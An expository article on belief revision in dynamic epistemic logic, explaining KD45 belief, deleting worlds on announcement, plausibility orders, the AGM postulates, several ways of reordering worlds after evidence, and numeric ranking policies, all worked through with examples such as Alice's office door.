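# Belief Revision in Dynamic Epistemic Logic: How Evidence Reorders a Single Agent's Possible Worlds

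## What is belief revision, and why does a simple model of belief fail at it?

Belief revision is the process by which an agent changes its beliefs in response to new information, especially information that contradicts them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, it became a subject of its own in the mid-1980s, when computer scientists' work on updating databases came together with philosophers' work on rational changes of mind. Dynamic epistemic logic is a family of logics that uses a model to represent what an agent believes. When an event brings new information, an operation turns the old model into a new one.

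*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small example. Someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two men are compatriots. It follows that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then the person learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. The four statements cannot all be true, so the person must give up at least one, but deductive logic doesn't determine which. It could be John's birthplace, Pedro's birthplace, the claim that they are compatriots, or even the new information. A theory of belief revision has to provide a way to choose.

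### Worlds, arrows and belief

The usual starting point is Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), which interprets knowledge and belief using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, so it makes every factual sentence true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who wonders whether there is a hen in her yard and whether there is a dog. These two questions give four possible worlds: both animals, only the hen, only the dog, and neither. Zoe cannot see the yard, but the hen clucks constantly and the dog never barks. If there is in fact a hen and no dog, she can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell "hen and dog" from "hen only". A diagram shows this with arrows from the actual world to each world she leaves open, including the actual world itself.

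A Kripke model formalizes this picture with a set W of worlds, an accessibility relation R (the arrows), and a valuation V that fixes which basic sentences are true in which worlds. R(w) is the set of worlds that the arrows reach from w. The agent believes φ at w, written Bφ, if φ is true in every world in R(w). Zoe believes there is a hen because both of her accessible worlds contain one. She has no belief either way about the dog.

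Read as a model of belief, the arrows lead to the worlds that, in the words of Caie, in *Doxastic Logic*, are "left open given all that the agent believes". The standard logic for this reading is KD45, whose name lists its axioms:

- K: B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ). The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. This holds in every Kripke model, whatever the arrows look like.
- D: Bφ → ¬B¬φ. The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. This holds when the relation is serial, meaning that at least one arrow leaves every world.
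- 4: Bφ → BBφ. An agent that believes φ believes that it believes φ (positive introspection). This holds when the relation is transitive: if arrows run from w to v and from v to u, one also runs from w to u.
- 5: ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ. An agent that does not believe φ believes that it does not (negative introspection). This holds when the relation is Euclidean: if arrows run from w to both v and u, one also runs from v to u.

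Transitivity and the Euclidean condition together imply that R(v) = R(w) for every world v in R(w). By transitivity, v reaches no world outside R(w), and by the Euclidean condition, v reaches every world in R(w). The agent therefore has the same beliefs at w and at every world it considers possible there, so its beliefs about its own beliefs are correct. Seriality ensures that R(w) is not empty. For one agent at one world, then, a KD45 belief state amounts to a non-empty set of worlds.

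KD45 lacks the principle Bφ → φ, which would make every belief true. That principle suits knowledge, and it holds when every world has an arrow to itself, as Zoe's worlds do. When an agent has a false belief, the actual world has no arrow to itself.

All of this describes an idealised agent that draws every logical consequence of its beliefs and has perfect access to its own mind. Caie thinks it is a mistake to ask whether KD45 is the true logic of ideal belief; he takes the axioms to codify one idealisation among several, each useful for some purposes. Others see drawbacks in the introspection axioms. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe an employer who claims to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. On one natural description, the employer believes that candidates of that gender are better qualified,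 but falsely believes that they do not hold this view. No model that satisfies positive introspection can represent this employer.

### Learning by deleting worlds

Hintikka's models are static, describing an agent's beliefs at one moment but not how those beliefs should change. The simplest dynamic addition is the public announcement, which models information that everyone accepts as certainly true. For a single agent, it is the simplest case of hard evidence. A public announcement of φ deletes every world where φ is false, along with the arrows to and from it, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The notation [!φ]ψ means "after φ is announced, ψ is true". Only truths can be announced in this logic, so [!φ]ψ holds trivially at any world where φ is false.

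Deletion works well for Zoe. If someone tells her, truly, that there is no dog, the two worlds with a dog disappear. Her actual world, "hen only", now has only one arrow, which points to itself, so she believes that there is a hen and no dog. She has gained a belief without losing any.

Belardinelli and Zhang use the example of Alice, who believes that she locked her office door before she left. Someone she trusts then tells her that the door was open. Let p be the sentence "Alice's office door is open". The model needs only two worlds: w, where the door is closed, and v, where it is open. Since Alice believes that the door is closed, the only arrow from each world goes to w. The door is in fact open, so v is the actual world. The model is serial, transitive and Euclidean, so Alice's initial beliefs satisfy KD45 even though she is wrong about the door.

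The announcement of p then changes the model as follows.

1. World w makes p false, so it goes.
2. The arrows from w to itself and from v to w go with it.
3. World v survives, but its only arrow led to w. R(v) is now empty.
4. Alice believes a sentence at v if it is true in every world in R(v). With no worlds there, every sentence passes the test.

Alice now believes that the door is open, that it is closed, and that two and two make five. Belardinelli and Zhang do the calculation with an event model, which represents an event as the agent sees it. Their model contains only one event, with the precondition p, so the result is the same as deletion.

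Alice's case is an instance of a general law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) states that Bp → [!¬p]Bψ is valid for every sentence ψ. If the agent believes p, then p is true in every accessible world, and an announcement of ¬p deletes exactly the worlds where p is true, so no accessible world survives. Deleting worlds keeps the arrows transitive and Euclidean but can destroy seriality, and with it axiom D.

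The collapse never happens to an agent who always has an arrow to the actual world. Announcements are true, so they never delete the actual world, and the agent always has at least that world left. Deletion therefore works as an account of growing knowledge. It fails for belief because beliefs can be false, and an agent with false beliefs most needs to revise them.

One could preserve KD45 by restricting what may be announced. In a "serial" version of the logic, every announcement has the form "φ is true, and the agent considers φ possible". If this is true at the actual world, then φ is true at some accessible world. By the Euclidean condition, that world can access itself, so the whole announcement is true there too. The world therefore survives, and the agent's beliefs stay consistent. But the restriction rules out the message Alice received, since she did not consider it possible that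 the door was open. The serial version thus excludes learning something that contradicts one's beliefs, which is the defining case of belief revision.

### Ranking the worlds

Alice's model doesn't record what she would fall back on if the worlds she leaves open turned out to be wrong. An example in the *Logic of Belief Revision* entry shows why this matters, though the entry uses it to make a point about sets of sentences. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry (p) and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob believes p, and he believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. Both then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still believes that she will vote for it, and Bob concludes that she will not. Before the news,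 both men had the same accessible worlds, those where p and q are both true, so no rule that uses only those worlds could give them different beliefs afterwards.

The standard remedy is to rank all the worlds by plausibility. van Benthem (2007), in *Dynamic logic for belief revision*, illustrates this with a train journey. He believes that his train will take him home on time, though he does not strictly know that it will not fly off the tracks. Worlds where the train stays on the tracks are more plausible than worlds where it flies off. Among the worlds where it stays on the tracks, those where it arrives on time are more plausible than those where it is late. Belief depends only on the most plausible worlds, but the worlds where the train flies off remain in the model with a low rank.

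Formally, a plausibility order is a relation ≤ on the set of worlds, where w ≤ v means that w is at least as plausible as v. It is reflexive, transitive and total, so that any two worlds are comparable, and every non-empty set of worlds has at least one most plausible member. The last condition rules out an endless sequence of ever more plausible worlds, in which "the most plausible worlds" would pick out nothing. (Some authors turn the order round. van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, put the most plausible worlds at the upper end, where the convention here puts them at the lower.) Two definitions do the work:

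- Belief: Bφ holds if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds.
- Conditional belief: B^ψ φ holds if φ is true in all the most plausible worlds among those where ψ is true.

Plain belief is conditional belief in which the condition ψ is trivially true, but conditional belief cannot be defined in terms of plain belief. Suppose Abe and Bob both consider the world where p and q are true the most plausible. Abe's second most plausible world is the one where p is false and q is true, while Bob's is the one where both are false. They have the same plain beliefs, including beliefs about their own beliefs, but conditional on ¬p, Abe believes q and Bob believes ¬q.

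Van Benthem notes that the idea of a best world still gives an accessibility relation. If we draw an arrow from every world to each of the most plausible ones, belief is again truth in all accessible worlds. Because every world points to the same non-empty set, the relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, so the KD45 axioms hold. The model therefore still cannot represent Belardinelli and Zhang's employer. Van Benthem and Smets describe a more general kind of model in which the order may vary from world to world, so introspection can fail.

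Alice's plausibility order puts w, where the door was closed, ahead of v, where it was open. She therefore believes ¬p, but conditional on p she believes p. If she takes the testimony as hard evidence, deletion removes w and leaves v as the most plausible world. She then believes that the door was open, and her beliefs are consistent. Truthful evidence never makes her beliefs contradictory, because it never removes the actual world and any non-empty set of worlds has a most plausible member. For factual sentences, her new beliefs are exactly the ones she previously held conditional on the evidence. This can fail for sentences about her own beliefs, because learning something changes the model and can change whether those sentences are true.

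Consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate, however, and true evidence can replace a true belief with a false one. Van Benthem and Smets give a model with three worlds in which the sentence p is true in the most plausible world, false in the next, and true in the least plausible, which is the actual world. The agent believes p, correctly but for the wrong reason. If truthful hard evidence then rules out the most plausible world, the agent shifts to the second and falsely believes ¬p.

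Another drawback of deletion, even on ranked worlds, is that it cannot be undone. Once w is deleted, no later evidence can make Alice believe again that her door was closed, even if her informant turns out to have looked at the wrong office. Soft evidence avoids this by moving worlds up or down the order and keeping all of them, and there are several rules for how far to move them. In Belardinelli and Zhang's version of Alice's story, v moves ahead of w.

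### The AGM postulates

Belief revision had a different kind of theory well before anyone revised Kripke models in this way. Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes, and Peter Gärdenfors on the connection between belief change and conditional sentences. In 1985 the three published *On the logic of theory change*, which studied how to remove a proposition from a theory and how to revise a theory to include one. It was the founding paper of what is now called the AGM theory, after their initials.

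In AGM theory, an agent's beliefs form a belief set K, a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Three operations change it. Expansion, K + φ, adds φ and everything that then follows, and removes nothing. Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision, K ∗ φ, adds φ and removes whatever sentences it must to keep the set consistent. The eight postulates below concern revision, and in them Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X.

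| Postulate | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ φ = Cn(K ∗ φ) | The agent believes everything that follows from its revised beliefs. |
| Success | φ ∈ K ∗ φ | After revising by φ, the agent believes φ. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ φ ⊆ K + φ | Revision yields no belief that simply adding φ would not yield. |
| Vacuity | If ¬φ ∉ K, then K + φ ⊆ K ∗ φ | If φ does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds φ. |
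| Consistency | If φ is consistent, so is K ∗ φ | Only contradictory evidence leads to contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If φ ↔ ψ is a logical truth, then K ∗ φ = K ∗ ψ | The wording of the evidence makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) ⊆ (K ∗ φ) + ψ | Revising by φ and ψ together yields nothing beyond revising by φ and then adding ψ. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬ψ ∉ K ∗ φ, then (K ∗ φ) + ψ ⊆ K ∗ (φ ∧ ψ) | If ψ is compatible with the beliefs revised by φ, nothing is lost by taking both at once. |

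The postulates' names vary between authors. For instance, Van Benthem and Smets use "Vacuity" for the condition on consistency and swap the names of the last two postulates.

Suppose that Alice, on learning that her door was open, does not rule out that the light was on. Superexpansion and Subexpansion together then require that revising by "the door was open and the light was on" leave her with the same beliefs as revising by "the door was open" and then simply adding that the light was on. A plausibility order guarantees this, because the most plausible worlds where both hold are exactly those among the most plausible open-door worlds where the light is on.

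The postulates also show what went wrong when Alice's beliefs collapsed. For factual sentences, deleting worlds from a plain Kripke model has exactly the effect of expansion, because ψ is true in all the accessible φ-worlds just when the agent already believed φ → ψ. If K + φ replaces K ∗ φ throughout the table, every postulate holds except Consistency, which fails exactly when the evidence contradicts a belief. Ranking the worlds restores Consistency and preserves the other postulates. Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a revision operation satisfies all eight postulates exactly when it can be obtained by arranging the worlds in concentric spheres around those the agent leaves open, and taking the φ-worlds in the narrowest sphere that contains any. The spheres are equivalent to a plausibility order, and the agent's conditional beliefs given φ are the sentences true in all of those φ-worlds.

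Success attracts the most criticism. It requires the agent to accept any evidence, however outlandish, though an agent might reasonably find some statements too implausible ever to believe. Van Benthem and Smets add that the latest information can override a long record of experience against it. They also point out that Success is safe only for sentences about the world outside the agent, since a sentence about the agent's own beliefs can become false when the agent accepts it.

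### Conditions on change and particular changes

The AGM postulates are conditions that any acceptable revision should meet, and they leave open how an agent meets them. In dynamic epistemic logic, one instead defines a particular change to a model, such as deleting worlds, and then works out which sentences are true afterwards. Van Benthem also notes that AGM theory concerns a single agent's beliefs about factual matters, while dynamic epistemic logic typically covers many agents and their beliefs about one another. He adds that AGM theory does not represent the event that triggers the change, while dynamic epistemic logic typically includes that event in the logic, whether it is a simple announcement or something more elaborate.

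Postulates and rules for changing models complement each other. The postulates require Alice to end up with consistent beliefs that include the open door, but we can't calculate what else she will believe without knowing how she orders the possible worlds. A rule for changing models lets us calculate all her beliefs, but it provides no independent standard for judging the result. Segerberg's dynamic doxastic logic lies between the two. It has an operator for "after revision by φ" and assumes that revision changes the model, but doesn't specify how. The postulates also place few constraints on a series of revisions, so later work added conditions on repeated revision.

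The step from sentences to models matters most when the evidence is about the agent itself. "Learning that one believes φ" can mean coming to believe φ, as Alice comes to believe that her door was open, or getting evidence that one already believes φ, as the biased employer might from their own hiring record. AGM revision covers only coming to believe φ, because its belief sets contain no sentences about the agent's beliefs. A Kripke model gives such sentences a truth value at every world, so it can represent both.

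## How does a piece of evidence reorder the worlds?

Alice's story had only two worlds, one where her office door was closed and one where it was open. There is only one way to put the second ahead of the first, so every rule for soft evidence gives the same answer. The rules give different answers once the evidence is true in several worlds of unequal plausibility, and four worlds are enough to show this.

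Suppose Alice goes home believing that her office door is locked (p) and the lights are off (q).

| World | Door | Lights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | locked (p) | off (q) | 0 |
| w2 | unlocked (¬p) | off (q) | 1 |
| w3 | locked (p) | on (¬q) | 2 |
| w4 | unlocked (¬p) | on (¬q) | 2 |

Alice believes p and q because both are true in w1, the most plausible world. She also has conditional beliefs. Given that the door is unlocked, she still believes the lights are off, because w2 is more plausible than w4. Given that the lights are on, she has no belief about whether the door is locked, because w3 and w4 are equally plausible. She then receives a message that the door is not locked. This evidence, ¬p, is true in w2 and w4.

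### Four operations on the order

Let φ be the evidence, best(φ) the set of most plausible φ-worlds in the old order, and ≤′ the new order. The notation w < v means that w is strictly more plausible than v.

Deletion, the operation for hard evidence, keeps only the φ-worlds and preserves their order, so w ≤′ v if and only if w ≤ v for any remaining worlds w and v. Here it removes w1 and w3, and w2 stays ahead of w4.

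Lexicographic upgrade, written ⇑φ, keeps all the worlds. It sets w ≤′ v if and only if one of these holds:

- φ is true in w and false in v;
- φ has the same truth value in w and v, and w ≤ v.

The new order ranks worlds first by whether they satisfy the evidence φ and then by the old order, much as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. Demey (2018), in *Some Remarks on the Model Theory of Epistemic Plausibility Models*, writes it as a union of three sets of pairs: the old order among φ-worlds, the old order among the other worlds, and every pair that runs from a φ-world to a world outside φ. In the example, the evidence is ¬p. The old order puts w2 before w4 among the ¬p-worlds and w1 before w3 among the p-worlds, so the new order is w2, w4, w1, w3. World w4, which was tied for last place, is now ahead of w1, the world that determined all of Alice's earlier beliefs.

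Conservative upgrade, written ↑φ, moves much less. It sets w ≤′ v if and only if one of these holds:

- w is in best(φ);
- neither w nor v is in best(φ), and w ≤ v.

The most plausible ¬p-world is w2, so w2 goes to the front and nothing else changes. The new order is w2, then w1, then w3 and w4 tied. A lexicographic upgrade gives the same order if it uses the stronger evidence that the actual world is one of the best φ-worlds. In effect, Alice treats the message "the door is unlocked" as if it had been "the door is unlocked and the lights are off". Pacuit (2012) notes in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic II* that the formal language may have no sentence that is true in exactly the best φ-worlds, so the equivalence holds for sets of worlds but not always for sentences.

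Restrained revision agrees with conservative upgrade except where worlds tie. It sets w ≤′ v if and only if one of these holds:

- w is in best(φ);
- neither w nor v is in best(φ), and w < v;
- neither w nor v is in best(φ), they were tied, and φ is true in w or false in v.

Again w2 goes to the front and w1 comes next. Worlds w3 and w4 were tied, and of the two, ¬p is true only in w4, so w4 now precedes w3.

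| Operation | Order after the evidence ¬p, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| Deletion | w2, w4 |
| Lexicographic upgrade | w2, w4, w1, w3 |
| Conservative upgrade | w2, w1, then w3 and w4 tied |
| Restrained revision | w2, w1, w4, w3 |

In all four rows, w2 is the single most plausible world, so Alice now believes that the door is unlocked and the lights are off, whichever operation she uses.

Unlike deletion, the three reorderings do not require φ to be true, so they can also model an agent misled by false evidence. If φ is true in no world, they leave the order unchanged.

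### Where the rules come from

Deletion entered dynamic epistemic logic as the public announcement, which Pacuit credits to Plaza (1989) and Gerbrandy (1999). The reorderings came from the belief revision literature. In *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011, first version 2006), Booth and Meyer trace lexicographic revision to Abhaya Nayak's work from 1993 onwards and conservative upgrade to Craig Boutilier, who published it in 1993 as "natural revision". They add that both ideas were already in a 1988 paper by Wolfgang Spohn.

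Booth and Meyer proposed restrained revision because they wanted any φ-world that was at least as plausible as some ¬φ-world to become strictly more plausible than it. Conservative upgrade fails this requirement, since it leaves w3 and w4 tied after the evidence ¬p. Restrained revision meets it with the fewest changes to the order. Booth and Meyer also show how to build the rule in two steps. The first is an operation that Odile Papini had studied, which keeps the old order and uses the evidence only to break ties. For Alice this gives w1, w2, w4, w3, and she still believes that the door is locked. The second step is a conservative upgrade, which moves w2 to the front.

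Van Benthem brought lexicographic and conservative upgrade into dynamic epistemic logic. He compares lexicographic upgrade to a social revolution in which an underclass becomes the upper class, and conservative upgrade, which he calls "elite change", to co-opting the leaders of the underclass while leaving the rest of society unchanged. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets then proposed an approach that, as van Benthem and Smets describe it, uses a single update rule for every case and puts the differences between policies into the representation of the incoming signal.

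Rott's *Shifting Priorities* (2009) catalogues 27 operations on belief states, including several that remove beliefs. His "radical revision" is easy to confuse with the "radical upgrade" of dynamic epistemic logic. Rott's term refers to Krister Segerberg's "irrevocable revision", which in effect deletes worlds, whereas "radical upgrade" refers to the lexicographic rule, which Rott calls "moderate".

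Of the many operations available, the literature keeps returning to three reorderings: lexicographic, restrained and conservative. Chandler and Booth (2022) explain why in *Elementary Belief Revision Operators*, where they prove that these are the only rules that satisfy the AGM postulates, the Darwiche-Pearl conditions on successive revisions, and one more requirement taken from voting theory. The requirement is that the new relative position of two worlds, neither of which is among the best φ-worlds, may depend only on their old relative position and on whether φ is true in each. A rule that moved every φ-world up by a fixed number of ranks would break this requirement, because the outcome would depend on how far apart the two worlds had been.

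Chandler and Booth show that without the exemption for the best φ-worlds, only lexicographic upgrade remains. They apply Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, treating the old order and the evidence as two voters whose rankings the new order has to combine. Arrow's conditions make one of the two a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. The dictator cannot be the old order, since the agent would then never accept evidence against its beliefs. So the dictator is the evidence, and a rule under which the evidence always prevails is lexicographic upgrade.

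### How far the agent trusts the source

Pacuit distinguishes the operations by the agent's opinion of the source. Deletion suits a source that the agent considers infallible. In van Benthem's example of a card game, a player who sees the Ace of Spades on the table knows that no one holds it any more, but an opponent's smile only makes it more likely that the opponent has a trump. Pacuit thinks "public announcement" is a misleading name for deletion, since listeners seldom consider speakers infallible. He suggests that "public observation" would be better, though perception can also fail.

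Deletion is a reasonable model if Alice goes back and finds the door standing open, but it assumes too much if a colleague merely tells her that it is open, because she could never accept a later correction. According to Rott, two successive irrevocable revisions amount to one revision by the conjunction of both pieces of evidence, and the conjunction of the colleague's report and its correction would be a contradiction. Chandler and Booth describe the guaranteed survival of every input as arguably undesirable.

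The other three operations treat the source as reliable but fallible, and they differ in how much of the order a message can overturn. Under lexicographic upgrade, Alice trusts the message more than anything she believed before, so even a world where she forgot both the door and the lights becomes more plausible to her than any world where the door is locked. This suits a message from a security guard who tried the handle. Under conservative upgrade, only the most plausible worlds where the message is true become the most plausible overall. Worlds where the message is true but something else is also amiss do not move up. Restrained revision gives the message slightly more weight, enough to settle questions on which she had no prior opinion.

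The same difference appears when a message tells the agent something it already believes. If Alice hears that the door is locked before she gets any bad news, conservative upgrade changes nothing, because w1 is already ranked first. Lexicographic upgrade gives w1, w3, w2, w4, and restrained revision gives w1, w2, w3, w4. Her beliefs are the same in every case, but the last two rules strengthen her belief about the door.

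Three short examples show the drawbacks of these assumptions. In each, the agent starts with only the stated belief and then receives two pieces of evidence.

In an example from Darwiche and Pearl, retold by Booth and Meyer, an agent sees an animal that appears to be a bird. As it comes closer, the agent sees that it is clearly red. An expert then establishes that it is not a bird. The agent should presumably still believe that it is red. But under conservative upgrade, seeing that the animal was red made only the red-bird world more plausible. Red and not-red are therefore still tied among the non-bird worlds, and the agent loses its opinion about the colour. Booth and Meyer quote Rott's complaint that natural revision accepts the latest input without reservation while the one before it is "treated with utter disrespect".

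An example from Booth and Meyer counts against lexicographic upgrade. A visitor to a wildlife park sees a creature that is clearly red but too far away to identify. A local person says that if it is red, it is a bird. The creature comes closer and is not a bird. The visitor should keep believing that it is red and reject the local person's rule. But lexicographic upgrade has ranked every world that fits the rule ahead of the one world that breaks it, where the creature is red and not a bird. So when the visitor learns that the creature is not a bird, they conclude that it isn't red.

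In the third story, also from Darwiche and Pearl, an investigator believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. The investigator then gets persuasive evidence that John did it, and later gets persuasive evidence that Mary did it. Darwiche and Pearl think the investigator should conclude that both did it.

| Story | Lexicographic | Conservative | Restrained | Answer its inventors favour |
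|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bird | red | no view on colour | red | red |
| Wildlife park | not red | red | red | red |
| John and Mary | both guilty | only Mary | only Mary | both guilty |

None of the other columns matches the last one. Deletion gives the same results as the lexicographic rule in all three stories, so it doesn't help either. The wildlife park and murder stories need opposite treatment because they differ in whether the earlier belief or the new evidence is better supported, which the order of worlds does not record. In the park, the first belief rests on direct observation and the next message on hearsay. In the murder case, Darwiche and Pearl take the new evidence to be better than the initial assumption that there was only one culprit. In response, Booth and Meyer argue that recent information does not always deserve precedence, and they conclude that the right rule depends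 on the context.

That makes it unattractive to assign each agent one permanent rule. Van Benthem compares the choice of rule to what speech act theorists call uptake, the way a hearer receives what a speaker says. On this view, the softness may lie in the agent's response rather than in the signal, and one agent can respond differently to different messages. Van Benthem and Smets note that the logic permits this, since a single formula can describe a lexicographic upgrade followed by a conservative one.

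Rott finds conservative revision too conservative and the lexicographic rule still fairly radical, so he describes a "bounded revision" in which a second sentence, the limit, sets the degree to which the agent accepts the evidence. The agent moves φ-worlds to the front, starting with the most plausible, for as long as the limit is true in them. If Alice's evidence is ¬p and the limit is q, the strict version moves w2 and stops before w4, where the lights are on, which gives the conservative order. A non-strict version goes one step further and also moves w4, which gives the lexicographic order. Bounded revision leaves open how the agent should choose the limit.

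### Why the order belongs in the model

After the message, all four versions of Alice have the same belief set, which contains ¬p, q and whatever follows from them, but their conditional beliefs differ. Given that she either did both things or forgot both, only w1 and w4 remain possible. After deletion or a lexicographic upgrade, w4 comes first, and she believes that the door is unlocked and the lights are on. After a conservative upgrade or a restrained revision, w1 comes first, and she believes that the door is locked and the lights are off. Conditions about the door or the lights alone distinguish the versions within each pair. Given that the lights are on, only the conservative Alice has no view about the door. Given that the door is locked, the Alice who deleted worlds has none left, so by definition she conditionally believes every sentence.

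Rott encodes a belief state as a list of sentences in order of priority, where the agent gives up low-priority sentences first. Before the message, Alice's list has p at the bottom and q above it. Conservative revision yields a list with ¬p at the bottom and q above it, so if the two conflict, she drops the new information. Lexicographic revision puts ¬p above q, so she drops q, her belief about the lights, instead. Her belief set contains both ¬p and q in either case and doesn't record their priority.

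Pacuit gives a similar case with two coins in separate drawers. Ann believes that both lie heads up and that their positions are independent. When she learns that the first lies tails up, she still believes under either rule that the second is heads. But conditional on the second being tails, she believes that the first is heads if she used the conservative rule and tails if she used the lexicographic rule.

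As the case of Abe and Bob showed, a belief set alone does not determine how an agent will revise. Darwiche and Pearl therefore replaced belief sets with epistemic states, which also contain whatever determines future revisions. Each of the four operations likewise takes an order and a sentence and returns an order, to which the next message can be applied.

An epistemic state may need more than a plausibility order. The three elementary rules imply that two agents with the same order will respond alike to any evidence, an assumption that Chandler and Booth acknowledge is controversial. The wildlife park example gives some reason to doubt it, since the visitor's order does not record which beliefs came from direct observation. *Expressiveness of Epistemic Spaces for Iterated Belief Change Operators* (Schwind, Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2026) proposes a general method for comparing how much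 different representations of an epistemic state can express. One simple way to enrich an order is to record how much more plausible one world is than another.

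## What do numerical degrees of plausibility add?

So far, the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 2 in Alice's table have only ordered her four worlds. Ranks of 0, 5, 9 and 9 would give the same order, and every rule described above would reorder the two tables in the same way. If the distances between ranks also matter, the tables describe different agents. Both believe that the office door is locked and the lights are off, but the second agent should need much more evidence to change her mind about the door.

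### Degrees of belief

Camargo's (2026) *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* uses models in which a function π assigns worlds natural numbers as ranks, written π(w). The agent has completely ruled out any world with no rank. As before, the agent believes what is true in all the worlds of rank 0. Graded belief extends this to higher ranks, so B_n φ holds if φ is true in every world whose rank is at most n. A larger n expresses a firmer belief because φ must be true in more worlds. The agent is certain of φ if φ is true in every world that has a rank.

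In Alice's model, the worlds up to rank 1 are w1 and w2. The lights are off (q) in both, but the door is locked (p) only in w1. So B_1 q holds and B_1 p does not, which means she is surer that the lights are off than that the door is locked. The order alone implies that comparison, but the numbers also measure how much surer she is.

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory expresses the same idea in terms of disbelief. The rank of a sentence is the lowest rank of any world where it is true, and this number measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it. For Alice, "the door is unlocked" has rank 1 and "the lights are on" has rank 2. B_n φ holds exactly when the rank of ¬φ is greater than n. In *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, Spohn (2009) adds that one could reserve "belief" for sentences whose negations rank above some threshold, and beliefs would still be consistent and closed under logical consequence.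 With a threshold of 1, Alice would believe that the lights are off and have no belief about the door.

### Six policies for changing the ranks

Hans van Ditmarsch proposed five ways of revising such a model in 2005. Camargo restates them for a single agent and adds a sixth, \*0, based on lexicographic upgrade. Each policy computes provisional ranks, then normalises them by subtracting the lowest from all of them, so that some world has rank 0. Without a world of rank 0, the agent would believe everything, as Alice did when she had no accessible worlds left.

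In the table, φ is the evidence, and min(φ) and max(φ) are the lowest and highest ranks of any φ-world before the revision. The last column gives Alice's normalised ranks for w1, w2, w3 and w4 after the message that her door is not locked.

| Policy | Provisional rank, φ-worlds | Provisional rank, other worlds | Alice's new ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| \*1 | π(w) | π(w) + 1 | 0, 0, 2, 1 |
| \*2 | π(w) | no rank | none, 0, none, 1 |
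| \*3 | π(w) | the larger of π(w) and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| \*4 | π(w) | max(φ) + 1 | 2, 0, 2, 1 |
| \*5 | π(w) − min(φ) | π(w) − min(¬φ) + 1 | 1, 0, 3, 1 |
| \*0 | π(w) | π(w) + max(φ) + 1 | 2, 0, 4, 1 |

For \*0, the highest rank of an unlocked-door world is 2, so each locked-door world moves up by 3. The provisional ranks are 3, 1, 5 and 2, and subtracting 1 gives the last row. This produces the lexicographic order w2, w4, w1, w3.

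Camargo reads \*1 as a response to mild evidence and \*2 as a response to something like a formal proof. Policy \*2 resembles deletion, except that the worlds it rules out stay in the model without a rank. If the door is locked, the actual world remains in the model, but Alice is certain of something false.

Under \*1 and \*3, w1 and w2 both end up at rank 0. Alice still believes that the lights are off, but she no longer has a view about the door, even though she has just received a message about it. Camargo uses a similar model to prove that these two policies violate Success, the AGM postulate that the agent believes the evidence after revising by it. By their formulas, both policies succeed if φ initially had rank 0. If φ had rank 1, the agent suspends judgment about it, and if φ had a higher rank, the agent still believes ¬φ. Camargo describes \*3 as a minimal way of making a revision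 succeed, but that is true only if the agent did not already disbelieve the evidence.

The other four policies satisfy his modal version of the AGM postulates, in which the belief set includes sentences about the agent's own beliefs, but the evidence must be factual and the agent must not be certain that it is false. He drops Consistency as a separate postulate because this restriction already excludes contradictory evidence. He also proves that no policy leads the agent to believe everything. He finds it surprising that four such different policies all pass. They do so because, after one revision, all four give rank 0 to the most plausible φ-worlds and to no others. The postulates constrain what the agent believes at that point, and the policies differ only in the ranks above 0.

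### Does \*0 fit AGM best?

Camargo therefore compares the four policies on what happens to those higher ranks, and he finds a fault in each of van Ditmarsch's.

Policy \*2 makes the evidence irrevocable, as deletion does, so the agent cannot later revise by ¬φ.

Policy \*4 gives all the worlds that conflict with the evidence the same rank, so it discards any earlier ranking among them. Camargo proves that if two agents rank the same set of worlds, however differently, and each revises by φ and then by ¬φ under \*4, they end up with identical ranks. If Alice hears that her door is unlocked and then that it is locked, \*4 gives the ranks 0, 1, 0, 1. She loses her belief that the lights are off, though neither message concerned the lights. Under \*0 the ranks are 0, 3, 2, 4, and she keeps that belief.

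Policy \*5 can weaken a belief in response to evidence for it. In a model with two worlds, one of rank 0 where p is true and one of rank 2 where p is false, the agent already believes p. Revising by p lowers the second world's rank to 1, so the agent now believes p less strongly.

By contrast, \*0 keeps every ranked world, preserves the distances among the φ-worlds and among the others, and always widens the gap between the two groups. Camargo concludes that \*0 best captures the intention behind AGM, citing Peter Gärdenfors's principle that agents should change their beliefs no more than necessary.

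That last step is doubtful, because the comparison leaves out the rules that change least. In Alice's case, conservative upgrade reverses one of the six pairs of worlds, w1 and w2, while \*0 reverses two pairs and breaks a tie, so conservative upgrade does better if minimal change is the test. Conservative upgrade also keeps all the worlds, doesn't merge ranks as \*4 does, and changes nothing when the agent already believes the evidence. Because \*0 produces the lexicographic order, it also gives the wrong answer in the wildlife park story, where the visitor ends up doubting the colour they saw.

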